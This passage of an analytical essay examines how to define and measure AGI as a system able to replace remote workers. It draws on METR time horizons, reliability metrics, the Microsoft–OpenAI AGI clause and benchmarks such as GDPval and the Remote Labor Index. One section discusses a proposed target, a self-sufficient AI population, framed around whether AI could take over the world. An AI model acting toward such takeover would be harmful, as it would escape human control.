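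Ord's model predicts an 80% horizon that is 0.32 of the 50% horizon, but the measured ratios are mostly lower. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model when Ord wrote, had horizons of 59 minutes at 50% and 15 minutes at 80%, a ratio of 0.25. Ord considered this close enough, given the noise in the data. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) quotes METR's figures for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes and 25 minutes, a ratio of 0.18. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) fitted curves to METR's newer data on the ten models with horizons of at least 100 minutes. For nine of them, the curves imply an 80% horizon at most a quarter as long as the 50% horizon. The older ratios are approximate because METR corrected a statistical mistake in March 2026 that had affected its measurements.

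This makes the 35 minutes in the table look optimistic. If the same 40-hour system followed METR's curve and had a ratio of a quarter, its 99% horizon would be 24 minutes. With GPT-5's ratio, it would be under 10 minutes.

These figures are extrapolations, because METR doesn't report a 99% horizon. Measuring one would take many more tasks, including very short ones that are hard to design and to time people on. A few faulty tasks would also distort the result. If the scoring were broken on one task in fifty, a perfect system couldn't reach 99%.

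### Where the estimates become unstable

METR's estimates are least certain for the strongest models. METR (2026) expanded its suite to 228 tasks in January 2026. Of these, 31 were eight hours or longer, and METR had measured human times for only five of the 31. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports the resulting uncertainty for Claude Opus 4.6, whose estimate of about 12 hours had a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and noted that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

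By June, the hardest tasks were too easy to establish an upper limit on Claude Mythos 5's abilities. METR (2026) ran the model on 38 of them before its release, but still judged that it probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research and development projects lasting several weeks. Mythos 5 sometimes misread nuanced instructions and, on an open-ended research task, made poor choices about which measures of success to pursue.

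METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds tasks that should take people far longer and tasks that are more open-ended. According to Newsroom America, some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models remain weaker at work that needs judgment. In one test, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful.

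In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) estimated how difficult each task is for AI and found that tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes were about equally difficult. A tenfold increase in horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to five hours.

The human times are uncertain too. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis to include this uncertainty, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3, and counting failed human attempts would raise them by 28% to 47%. Even if Ord's formula were exactly right, a 2.3-fold error in either direction means the 40-hour system's half-life could be from 17 to 92 hours, and its 99%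 horizon from 15 to 80 minutes.

The gap between benchmark tasks and ordinary work may be larger. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares 80% horizons based on METR's chart with figures from inside AI companies. The chart-based horizons are 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. Naam estimated the chart-based horizons by converting scores on another index, so part of the gap may come from the conversion. Still, a gap this large is a good reason not to quote a software horizon as if it applied to a whole job.

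### Recovery, repeated failures and review

In both formulas, one mistake means the whole task fails. In practice, a bookkeeper who types a wrong amount may notice and fix it when the accounts don't balance. If a system fixes 90% of its own errors, a 99% success rate per step becomes 99.9%, and its success rate on a 100-step task rises from 37% to 90%. Improving its ability to check its work can therefore help as much as a tenfold cut in the errors it makes at each step.

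Ord found a hint that people recover from mistakes better than AI does. In METR's data, people succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. If their failure rate were constant, they would succeed on about 6% of 12-hour tasks, but they succeeded on more than 20%. They may have been correcting earlier mistakes, but the same pattern could appear if some people were better than others, because the strong ones would account for most of the successes on long tasks.

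A mixture of easy and hard tasks can have the same effect on an AI's results. Suppose half of the tasks have a half-life of one hour and the other half have a half-life of 16 hours. The AI would then succeed on 73% of one-hour tasks and 45% of four-hour tasks. Someone who assumed a single constant failure rate, based on the one-hour result, would expect only 28% at four hours. They might conclude that the AI becomes less likely to fail as a task goes on, even though the failure rate is constant within every task.

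In February 2026, Ord changed his mind and concluded that AI agents' failure rates probably decline during a task. Zhao replies that METR's success curves can't show this, for the reason in the last example. Zhao instead looks at how often two runs of the same task both succeed, which helps separate hard tasks from bad luck. The results give no sign of a declining failure rate. In METR's older data, they suggest a rising rate for all five of the strongest models, but in the newer data the result depends on how METR obtained the human times. All of this rests on assumptions that can't be tested with the data. The half-life is still useful for quick estimates, but it isn't an established law.

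Failures also tend to repeat on the same tasks. Ord's formula suggests that a system with a 50% chance of completing a task could just try again, but METR found that this often wouldn't help. GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks near its horizon, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A second attempt is useful only for the tasks with mixed results, and only if someone can tell which attempt was right.

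The other omission is review. If a review catches 80% of errors, reliability rises from 95% to 99%, because only a fifth of the 5% gets through. The reviewer has to catch errors that the worker missed, which is less likely if both are copies of the same model. Human review also takes time. Comparing the AI with a human worker is fair only if both get the same review.

Suppose the bookkeeper from the earlier example now has every ability the job needs and does 40 tasks a week. At 99% reliability per task, 67% of weeks are free of errors. At 95%, only 13% are. Over a 50-week year, the bookkeeper would make 20 errors at 99% reliability and 100 at 95%. A review that catches 80% of errors would reduce the 100 to 20.

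The effect of 20 errors a year depends on where they occur. If they all involve invoices in foreign currencies, the owner can give those invoices to someone else and stop worrying about the rest. But if any of the 2,000 tasks could contain an error, the owner has to check them all.

### Reliability beyond the average

Average success doesn't distinguish between these two bookkeepers. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, borrow from aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical industries to measure what the average leaves out. Their twelve metrics cover four properties: consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. Calibration is part of predictability, and safety here means that failures do limited damage. For the bookkeeper, the main differences are these:

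| Property | What goes wrong without it | How to test it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average success | Too many tasks are wrong | Score many different tasks |
| Consistency | The same invoice is right on Monday and wrong on Tuesday | Repeat the same task |
| Robustness | A new date format in the bank file causes errors | Reword the request, change formats, make tools fail |
| Calibration | The bookkeeper is as sure of wrong entries as of right ones | Compare stated confidence with results |
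| Limited severity | A mistake pays a supplier twice or deletes the ledger | Record the damage from each failure |

Their measure of consistency gives a system a score of (2p − 1)² on a task, where p is the fraction of attempts that succeed. Five successes in five attempts score 1, and four in five score only 0.36. Five failures in five also score 1, since a system that always fails is perfectly consistent. Two systems can therefore have the same average success but different consistency. If one always succeeds on eight tasks out of ten and always fails on the other two, it averages 80% and scores 1. If the other has an 80% chance on every task, it also averages 80% but scores 0.36. An employer would find the second system much harder to plan around.

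Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released from early 2024 to mid-2026, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks that involve web browsing, files and multi-step reasoning. τ-bench simulates customer service for an airline, where the system can issue refunds and change bookings. The researchers used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks, because earlier work had found mistakes in the other 24. They ran each task five times, reworded each request five ways, made tools fail 20% of the time and changed data formats. They also asked the systems how confident they were, and used a language model to check for broken rules.

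Over two years of releases, accuracy rose a lot, but overall reliability improved only slightly. Reliability rose moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Systems that could solve a task often did not solve it consistently, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Most systems handled broken tools well, but many still did worse when only the wording of a request changed. Calibration improved noticeably. Models got better at telling right answers from wrong ones on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models were worse at it than earlier ones.

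The strongest models also broke fewer rules, and serious violations were rare. The most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount, which would matter a lot in bookkeeping. The researchers keep safety out of their overall score because a system that behaves well 99% of the time and does catastrophic damage the other 1% could still have an excellent average.

The study used only two benchmarks, with one scaffold each, which is a narrow basis for judging remote work, and stronger models have come out since. It supports the claim that accuracy and reliability can improve at different rates better than it supports any estimate of how reliable the best systems are in December 2026.

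### Whether more nines were what agents lacked

Sholto Douglas, an Anthropic researcher, thought in 2025 that people were giving nines of reliability too much weight. He had once considered reliability the main limit on AI agents, but came to think missing context and the scope of the task mattered more. In his view, models could solve very hard problems when given a clear brief and everything they needed, but did worse when the task was vague or they had to find out for themselves what mattered. *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy* takes a similar view of agents in late 2025, and also cites gaps in specific skills, especially computer use.

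METR's time horizons can't settle this because METR gives the AI complete instructions. METR's comments on Mythos 5 support Douglas's view, since misreading instructions and choosing the wrong things to measure are problems of context and scope. Higher reliability on well-specified tasks would not fix them. Retrying wouldn't either, because a system that doesn't know the owner's rule about travel expenses will apply the wrong rule every time.

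Karpathy's account seems to fit better once a system has the context and can handle the scope. At that point, rare errors still determine whether anyone can let it run the payroll unsupervised.

### Choosing the bar

A fixed figure such as 99% is the simplest requirement. It is easy to understand and allows comparisons between systems and over time. But it means little until someone defines what counts as one task. The bookkeeper who gets 99% of tasks right has no errors in only 67% of weeks, so a seller could quote the first number and a critic the second. At the 90% in the criteria drafted for Manifold's question, this bookkeeper could average four mistakes a week and less than one error-free week a year.

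Under a fixed figure, a typo in a memo also counts the same as a wrong salary. High figures take many tasks to check. To show with 95% confidence that a system is at least 99% reliable, a tester needs to see it complete 299 independent tasks without a failure.

It makes more sense for an employer to base the requirement on the cost of errors. Suppose the owner of a small firm accepts an average loss of one dollar per task. The bookkeeper can then misfile one receipt in five if each takes $5 to correct, but can get only one tax return in 2,000 wrong if each wrong return costs $2,000. Safety-critical industries set their requirements this way, and Rabanser and colleagues cite the US aviation regulator's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. Rabanser and colleagues also want the requirement to rise with autonomy, since a system that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably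 on the rest may be a good assistant to someone who checks its work but unacceptable on its own.

A bar based on cost has a serious drawback in a definition, though, because firms lose different amounts from the same mistake. One system could count as AGI at a design studio but not at a bank. The cost of the worst errors, such as Karpathy's example of leaked Social Security numbers, is also hard to estimate.

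The working definition requires parity, meaning that the machine is at least as reliable as competent people in the same job. Parity partly accounts for the harm mistakes do, because employers don't usually keep people whose mistakes do too much damage. It also doesn't require perfection in jobs where people make mistakes every week. An owner may still want a machine to be more careful than a person before using it, but the machine can have the ability without meeting that condition.

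Parity depends heavily on the human baseline. In a forum discussion, *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*, participants compare AI's success rate at each task length with people's rate rather than with a fixed percentage. People also fail more often on longer tasks. Once an AI's success rate declines no faster than theirs, it may not fall behind at any length, and the estimated horizon becomes absurdly long. One commenter expects that people with better incentives would set a higher standard, but that AI would probably reach it too. A tester should therefore measure people who do the job for a living, with their usual tools, time and pay.

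The best requirement is that the AI make each kind of error no more often than a human whose work gets the same review, with extra caution about mistakes that many copies would share. Matching the human error rate on average isn't enough. A human bookkeeper who misunderstands a new tax rule harms a few clients, but if thousands of firms use the same model, they could all file returns with the same error in the same week.

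Suppose competent bookkeepers get 2% of ledger entries and 0.1% of payments wrong. A system that gets 0.5% of entries and 0.3% of payments wrong makes fewer mistakes overall, because there are far more entries than payments. It still fails the requirement, because it gets payments wrong three times as often as the bookkeepers do.

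## Wording the definition so that it measures ability and not adoption

Sarma and colleagues show how people talk past each other about AGI with the example of a researcher who predicts "AGI by 2030" and an economist who predicts "no major labor impact until 2045." Both may be right, because a laboratory could build a system in 2030 that does nearly every remote job well, and the employment figures could still look ordinary in 2044.

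In the first of the three RAND stages, a capability exists, most likely inside the company that built the system. In the second, it is deployed in widely used products or workflows. The third, societal transformation, begins when AI has a measurable, large-scale effect on areas such as productivity, jobs or national security. AI researchers usually forecast the first stage and economists the third, so their dates can differ by 15 years even if they agree about AI.

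Different decisions depend on different stages. Safety measures should depend on what a system can do, because a dangerous system can do harm before many people use it. Labor and education policy can wait for signs of transformation. In wargames held in 2024, participants' policy recommendations varied widely with how they defined AGI and how much warning they expected.

The remote-worker definition refers to the first stage, which is the hardest to observe. Sarma and colleagues doubt that controlled tests can establish whether a system has broad, real-world capabilities. Some frameworks use training compute as a proxy for ability because regulators can observe it more easily. But the same amount of compute can produce systems of very different ability, and a company can keep a model's training compute just under a threshold.

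### Four devices and what they let through

The simplest way to measure ability and not adoption is to write "could" instead of "does". *My AI Opinions* separates AI that "could do" 90% of knowledge-work jobs from AI that "does do" even half of them, and calls the time between the two the diffusion gap. If the definition said "does", slow purchasing by firms would delay the date at which a system counted as AGI. But "could" needs conditions, because a model might be able to run a payroll only after another year of training, or only after the firm has redesigned its payroll around the model. The drafter should therefore specify a system that already exists, with no further development.

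A feasibility clause makes the definition depend on whether the system can feasibly do the work, regardless of whether anyone has adopted it. This is useful in surveys and forecasting questions, because respondents otherwise add their own guesses about how employers will behave. However, an engineer may consider an 18-month integration project feasible, while the owner of a three-person firm would not. People also say "not feasible" when they mean "too expensive", so their judgments can still depend on cost.

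A more concrete approach is to ask whether the work would get done if a willing employer gave the system the job and treated it like a new contractor. This excludes the effects of habit, distrust and the developer's decision not to release the system. A tester can also approximate this hypothetical case with a real firm that agrees to take part. But an employer who wants to make money won't pay ten times a bookkeeper's wage, so the drafter has to specify that the hypothetical employer will pay whatever the system costs, and also limit how much work the employer will do to accommodate it.

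Finally, the definition sets aside legal bans and customers' preference for humans. Otherwise, a new law could change whether a system counts as AGI, and the same system could count in one country but not in another. Preferences are harder to set aside than laws because customers sometimes prefer a person for a reason that reflects the system's ability. If callers ask for a human because the system misunderstands them, their preference is evidence of a missing ability. A tester can check by having judges compare the work without knowing who did it. If they still prefer the human's work, the system is doing something worse.

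A few remote jobs also depend on the worker being a person. An addiction counselor may be valuable to clients partly because she has recovered from addiction herself, and better software still wouldn't have that history. The 90% threshold allows for such jobs.

### One job in six situations

The table applies the working definition to the bookkeeper's job. "Yes" means only that the job counts toward the 90%, since a system that could do just this job would be far from AGI.

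| Situation | Does the job count? | Who might disagree |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The system can't do the whole job | No | Someone who counts tasks, if it can do most of them |
| It can do the job, but its developer hasn't released it | Yes | Someone who accepts only evidence that outsiders can check |
| It is on sale, but the law requires a human | Yes | Someone who defines AGI by its economic effect |
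| The law allows it, but it costs more than a person | Yes, with the price stated | Someone who includes cost in the definition |
| It costs less than a person, but no firm uses it | Yes | Someone who suspects that firms have found a fault |
| Firms use it | Yes, if it does the whole job | Someone who thinks people are doing part of the work |

Outsiders may learn only months later that an unreleased system could do the job, so the date of AGI could become clear only in retrospect. A developer's private claim to have such a system still needs evidence.

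The fourth row is the most seriously disputed. Cotra's virtual professional, FutureSearch's definition and the expert survey that Aguilera Briones cites all include cost. A good argument for including it is that cost is partly a matter of engineering. A system that uses an enormous amount of electricity to reconcile a ledger is poor technology, regardless of what employers think of it.

But including cost makes the verdict depend on wages. Suppose the system costs $30 for work that takes a person an hour, and bookkeepers cost $50 an hour in one city and $8 in another. The system would count as able to do the job in the first city but not in the second. If wages in the second city rose above $30, it would count as able there too, even though the software hadn't changed. Someone who cares about cost can avoid this by giving two dates, one for when a system could do the work at any price and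 one for when it could do it for less than a specified wage.

Even the last row needs a condition, because firms can start using an AI for a job before it can do the whole job. A firm might give its books to an AI and have a clerk handle the phone calls and fix the payments. A survey would record that the firm uses AI for bookkeeping, even though the clerk still did part of the job. Measuring adoption can therefore make AGI seem to arrive earlier than it really does, as well as later.

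### The Microsoft–OpenAI clause

In 2019 Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI, which planned to license some of its "pre-AGI technologies". Under their contract, Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI. The contract later became public as an exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Sam Altman. According to *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed*, it defines AGI in almost the same way as OpenAI's charter. Willison (2026) remarks in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* that an agreement like this needs a more concrete definition.

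OpenAI and Microsoft tried to define AGI in a 2023 agreement. The news site The Information reported the following year that, under the agreement, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems had the "ability to generate" the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. The Deep View adds that Microsoft was entitled to $93 billion of this, and that OpenAI's board would decide when to declare AGI.

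The reported wording of this test refers to the ability to generate profits, though people often describe it as a test of profits earned. OpenAI's systems could have passed before earning any money, and the board would have had to estimate what they might earn. That gives up the main advantage of a financial test, that an accountant can check it. The result would still depend on prices and competitors.

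In October 2025, Microsoft (2025) announced that an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration of AGI. Much still depended on the verdict:

- OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI. Reuters' *OpenAI’s AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract* puts the share at about 20%.
- Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first.
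- Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, would be the only one to offer OpenAI's models to software developers until AGI.

Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products would last through 2032 either way. The panel reduced a conflict of interest, since OpenAI could otherwise have declared AGI itself and stopped paying out a fifth of its revenue. Aguilera Briones argues that anyone assessing a definition should ask who wrote it, who certifies it and who gains from the verdict. He says a definition whose author profits from it is less suitable as a public standard, though not necessarily false. The panel changed who certified AGI but not how it was defined, and in February 2026 the companies said the contractual definition was still the same.

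Two months later the companies stopped relying on it and used fixed dates instead. Microsoft (2026) announced that OpenAI's payments would continue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI’s technology progress" and up to a total cap. Microsoft's license would still run through 2032 but would no longer be exclusive. The announcement doesn't mention AGI. Willison took it to mean that the clause no longer applied, and The Decoder also reported that the clause was gone.

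Reuters compares the clause with catastrophe bonds, which pay out to insurers after disasters. Early versions had vague conditions, and one led to a five-year legal fight after a 2008 hurricane. Newer bonds use conditions that are easy to observe, such as the wind speed at a particular place. Drug company mergers similarly use payments that depend on whether a regulator approves a treatment by a certain date. AGI has no comparable measure, so a contract that depends on it could easily lead to a dispute.

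Investors may still be using such conditions. Reuters cites a report that part of Amazon's investment in OpenAI could depend on OpenAI going public or achieving AGI. GeekWire found that Amazon's filings describe an event that would require Amazon to buy the remaining OpenAI shares within five business days, but Amazon redacted the definition of that event.

### Defining AI by its effects

Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, proposed measuring a much larger outcome. In a 2025 podcast, he dismissed the idea of companies declaring for themselves that they have reached an AGI milestone. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, quotes him as saying, "The real benchmark is: the world growing at 10 percent." At that rate, the world economy would double in about seven years, compared with 23 years at 3% growth.

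"Transformative AI", which Cotra's 2020 report forecasts, is also defined by its effect. Sarma and colleagues trace the term to a 2016 definition by Holden Karnofsky, then at Open Philanthropy. Forecasters often take it to mean a tenfold acceleration in economic growth, or the automation of a substantial fraction of cognitive labor.

The case for these definitions is that most people care about outcomes, and outcomes are harder to fake. A finance minister planning for tax revenue needs to know whether the economy will grow, and a system that nobody uses won't make it grow. A company can train a model to do well on a known test, but not to raise the world's measured output. Outcomes also reflect abilities that no tester thought to include.

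Outcomes depend on too many things besides ability. Reuters asks whether anyone could measure AI's superiority at valuable work if it hasn't been deployed, or if legal or ethical concerns slow its use. Profit is also a poor measure of ability. If three companies released equally capable remote workers and cut prices to compete, their customers would receive most of the benefit, and all three might earn less than $100 billion. Apple earns roughly that much in a year, mainly from phones and related services, which have little to do with general intelligence.

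Economic growth can be a misleading measure of AI's ability even when adoption is complete. In the pessimistic case of Epoch AI's model, unlimited remote work raises output to only about 1.5 times its current level. Spread over ten years, that increase would add about four percentage points to ordinary annual growth of 3%, for a total of about 7%. An AI that did every remote job in the economy would therefore still fall short of Nadella's benchmark.

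Outcomes also come too late for some purposes. Before a system produces 10% growth, a government needs to know whether that system could attack its power grid. For someone forecasting tax receipts or wages, though, an outcome is the better target, and "10% growth" is a clearer name for it than "AGI".

### A target that includes deployment on purpose

In early 2026, Planned Obsolescence, a newsletter that Cotra edits, proposed a completely self-sufficient AI population as another target. This is a set of AI systems, together with the chips, power plants, factories and robots they depend on, that could keep copying itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. The systems would have to repair their data centers, mine quartz, make chips and eventually invent new technology as materials ran short.

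The proposal's author admits that this isn't a measure of capability alone. AI might be able to run everything even while people still built and maintained the power plants. If the people then died, the AI might not be able to build and deploy robots quickly enough to keep the grid running. The author calls this dependence on deployment "a feature rather than a bug" for two reasons.

Once AI can handle every part of its own production, the author expects AI companies and chipmakers to race to automate, because it will be faster and cheaper. Regulation, culture and physical bottlenecks might delay widespread adoption within the AI industry by a couple of years at most. Anyone who strongly disagrees with this prediction has a real disagreement about the future, and the forecast should reflect it.

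The other reason is the purpose of the forecast. The author works on whether AI could take over the world, and AI systems that killed everyone before they could maintain themselves would also destroy themselves. It therefore matters whether the robots exist, because an AI can't keep its power running with robots nobody has built.

These are good reasons for someone studying that risk. The author thinks such a population might exist within five years and more likely than not will within ten. Many people who say AGI is already here would find that prediction crazy. A vivid target shows this disagreement more clearly than a phrase like "virtually all cognitive tasks".

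It would be a poor substitute for the remote-worker definition, though, because it requires physical work on an enormous scale and nobody can run the test. The author also expects an ambiguous period in which robots do most of the work and it isn't clear whether the few remaining humans are replaceable. If people were still maintaining the power plants in 2036, the forecast would have failed, but we wouldn't know whether AI lacked the ability or companies had kept their staff anyway. Learning from a missed forecast requires separate predictions for ability and adoption.

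### Onboarding, scaffolds and company data

The hardest cases to classify come after an employer has agreed to use the system. *My AI Opinions* counts the time needed to onboard and train AI for specific uses as part of the diffusion gap. On that view, a system that needs six months of setup at every firm might already be AGI. It would not be AGI if it were allowed only the setup a contractor gets, because no contractor gets six months of engineering before starting.

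Suppose a human bookkeeper would need a login, two years of ledgers and two days of the owner's time. If the owner won't give an AI the login because of security worries, the problem is adoption, since the AI hasn't received what a person would get. If the AI has the login but can't find the supplier contracts in a badly organized shared drive, it lacks an ability, because a competent person would look through the folders or ask someone.

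Unwritten knowledge works the same way. Perhaps the owner has never written down that one customer may pay 60 days late. A person would learn this by asking, or by noticing the pattern and checking. If the firm has to write a 40-page manual of such rules before the AI can start work, the staff are making up for the AI's weakness at learning on the job.

Whether a scaffold counts as part of the system depends on who builds it and how often. A developer might build one tool that lets its AI use ordinary accounting software at any firm, and that tool is part of the system, just as a screen reader is part of how a blind bookkeeper works. If engineers have to spend three weeks building a new scaffold for each client, the clients are buying engineering work along with the AI.

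Under this rule, a job can begin to count when a developer releases a better scaffold, even if the model inside it hasn't changed, because the missing scaffold was a real obstacle to the work. Someone who thinks of ability as a property of the model would object that the model could do the job all along.

Better scaffolds may not fully make up for agents' weak memory and learning. Planned Obsolescence argues that even a perfect prompt or workflow would not have done so for the agents of early 2026.

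*My AI Opinions* also gives a reason to expect the boundary between ability and adoption to become easier to draw. Adopting computers was hard because firms needed IT departments, security experts and specialist software. AGI could do that work itself and plan the staff training, so a firm might sign a contract one day and have the AI start connecting itself to the firm's systems the next. If people still have to do months of technical work to set up a system, it probably can't do the job of an IT consultant, which is also a remote job.

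It is better to count the hours of skilled human help than the calendar time, because a firm may take four months to approve a supplier while nobody helps the AI work. A system that needs two days of explanation after a four-month security review passes the bookkeeper's test, while one that needs 120 hours of custom engineering fails it, even if it starts within three weeks.

A definition based on these choices could read:

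> An existing AI system meets the definition if it could do at least 90% of the listed remote jobs, both by number of workers and by type of job, for an employer willing to use it at any price. It must do each whole job at least as reliably as competent people, with only the onboarding and review that a human contractor would get. It does not matter whether anyone has released, permitted or bought the system. Any assessment should state what it costs to run.

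Two people could still disagree about how much onboarding a contractor gets in a particular job. They can find out by hiring one.

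## Testing a system on real remote work

Hiring a system for a real job would be the most direct test of the remote-worker definition, but it takes months and needs an employer willing to take the risk. Researchers have mostly used tests that are easier to run. An exam costs very little to run but covers little of what a job involves. Simulated offices and real commissioned projects cover more.

### Exams and demonstrations

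The best models now get nearly everything right on some exams that are hard for experts. OpenAI's launch page for GPT-6 Astra lists scores of 96.0% for Astra and 92.6% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. But human judges found Fable 5's work on freelance projects at least as good as a professional's only 15.8% of the time.

An exam question usually contains everything needed to answer it and has one right answer. A high score is good evidence that a system has the knowledge a job requires, but it isn't evidence about reliability over a month of work or about most of the abilities on the checklist for feature-completeness. A low score doesn't rule out that a system can do a job, since most competent bookkeepers would do badly on GPQA.

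Demonstrations can involve much harder and longer work. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the new models designed three working electronic devices from scratch and formalized the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. Few remote jobs require anything so difficult. But a list of successes doesn't show how many other attempts failed, and the definition also requires high reliability.

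### Simulated offices

APEX-Agents, from the company Mercor, gives a system tasks from investment banking, management consulting and corporate law, along with a deliberately messy set of files. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026), a comparison for Epoch AI, describes one task that asks whether the data exposed in a breach counts as personal data under EU law. The folder also contains files about an unrelated client and other countries' privacy laws. The 480 tasks take experts about two hours each on average, and a language model grades the answers against a list of facts.

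The best score on APEX-Agents was 30% in February 2026. By June, according to Mercor's *Claude Fable 5 tops APEX-SWE with a 20-point lead*, Gemini 3.5 Flash had reached 49.6% and Fable 5 45.0%, each with a margin of error of about four points. These scores give some evidence of whether a system can find what it needs in an unfamiliar firm's files, which a drop-in worker has to do in the first week. They don't show what share of a lawyer's work a system can do, because the task writers used language models to make the tasks harder. The benchmark also leaves out clients, colleagues and any work that lasts longer than one task.

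OSWorld 2.0 tests computer use. In OpenAI's results, GPT-6 Astra scores 72.6% and takes roughly 40 minutes per task, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol scores 65.7% and takes roughly 75 minutes. Claude Opus 5 scores 70.2%. The figures cover only the tasks that work without internet access, so we can't tell from them whether Astra would do better with live websites than the incomplete bookkeeper described earlier, which had trouble with them.

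The OSWorld figures also include partial credit, so a system that did 73% of the steps in every task but never finished one would score about the same as Astra. Partial credit may also explain why two reported scores on another test, Agents' Last Exam, differ so much. OpenAI lists 53.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, while The Aggregate Digest (2026) lists a pass rate of 30.6% for what appears to be the same model. The two figures could also come from different scaffolds. An employer would care much more about the pass rate, because someone has to find and finish whatever the system left undone.

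AutomationBench tests how well AI systems automate office work. Astra scores 41.4%, Claude Fable 5.1 scores 31.4%, and GPT-5.6 Sol scores 18.1%. Astra's score is more than twice its predecessor's, so this ability is improving fast, but the score is still far too low for an employer to hand over the work without checking it. The test covers routine multi-step work, but not live calls or the months of shared history that an employee builds up with a client.

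Simulations of a whole business address that last gap. In Vending-Bench, which the start-up Andon Labs released in early 2025, a model runs a vending-machine business for many simulated days. It orders stock, sets prices and pays a daily fee, and is scored on what the business is worth at the end. Claude 3.5 Sonnet made a profit in most runs. But every model had some runs that went wrong after it misread a delivery schedule or forgot an order, and the models rarely recovered.

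Those models are far behind the current ones, so their scores are of little use now. The design is still valuable because a mistake in week two can ruin the results in month four, which a test made up of separate tasks can't show. It gives evidence about memory and recovery from errors, but not about breadth, since running one small shop requires few of the abilities needed across thousands of remote jobs.

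### GDPval

OpenAI's GDPval covers 44 occupations in which people do much of the work digitally, drawn from the nine industries that contribute most to US output. Experts wrote 30 tasks for each occupation, 1,320 in all, and professionals take about seven hours on average to do one. In one task, an account manager at a medical equipment company has to prepare a quote from a price sheet while following World Health Organization standards.

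In GDPval, expert judges compare the AI's result with a professional's and choose the better one or call it a tie. The usual score is the share of wins and ties. GPT-5.2 Pro led in February 2026 with 74%. In April, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* listed 84.9% for GPT-5.5, 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. OpenAI's tables for GPT-6 Astra don't include GDPval.

Two equally good professionals would each win or tie somewhat more than half of their comparisons, so 84.9% is well above parity on these tasks. But the score counts tasks, so it doesn't show that GPT-5.5 could do 85% of jobs, or even one whole job. A system could also win most comparisons by writing clearer documents and still make a serious mistake in some of the others.

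GDPval gives better evidence of breadth than any other test here. But each task is a single request with all the relevant material attached or available on the web. Brand and Burnham also found that about 5% of the tasks now give AI an unintended advantage. One task is to analyze the energy market in the first half of 2025 as though that period were still in the future, but a model with web access can look up what happened.

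### The Remote Labor Index

The Remote Labor Index uses work that people have already done, mostly for paying clients. For *Remote Labor Index*, a paper from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) recruited 358 freelancers on the platform Upwork, where they had worked an average of 2,341 hours. The freelancers offered 550 past projects at an average price of $41 each. The researchers filtered these and added some from elsewhere to reach the final 240. These projects fall into 23 of Upwork's 64 categories and represent over 6,000 hours of work worth about $144,000.

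Each project has a brief, the input files and the professional's finished work. One project is to make five short animations of a new pair of earbuds from a few photographs. Others are to create a web game, a furniture layout for an apartment or an interactive map of world happiness scores. The average project took the professional 28.9 hours and cost $633, but the medians were only 11.5 hours and $200.

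Three people compare the AI's work with the professional's, and the majority decides whether it passes. They judge whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work and whether it meets the brief at least as well as the professional's. The AI's work can have minor flaws and still pass if the professional's work has similar ones. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

The judges agreed with each other 94.4% of the time, but this is weak evidence that their judgments were reliable, because two judges who each failed 97% of projects at random would agree about 94% of the time. The researchers' own checks are better evidence. They reviewed every project the AI had passed, and found no wrongly failed work in a random sample of 50.

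In October 2025, the best system, an agent called Manus, automated six projects, or 2.5%. It would have earned $1,720 of the $144,000, or 1.2%, so the projects it automated were cheaper than average. GPT-5 automated 1.7% of the projects.

The next big jump came in July 2026, when the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. The previous best was 4.2%. If the 240 projects were a random sample of such work, the 95% confidence interval for Fable 5 would be about 12% to 21%.

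Some early reports, including Import AI (2026), gave Fable 5's rate as 16.1%. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* explains that judges had evaluated only 218 of the 240 projects before the US government restricted access to the model. Passing 35 of 218 gives 16.1%, and the rate would have been 14.6% if Fable 5 had failed the other 22. The Center for AI Safety and the leaderboard in Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* now show 15.8%, or 38 of 240. This is probably the result of the completed run, although neither page explains the change.

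The leaderboard has no results for Fable 5.2 or any GPT-6 model. Those models have improved a lot on AutomationBench and similar tests, so 15.8% is probably too low for the best systems of December 2026, but nobody has published a figure showing by how much.

### How the projects fail

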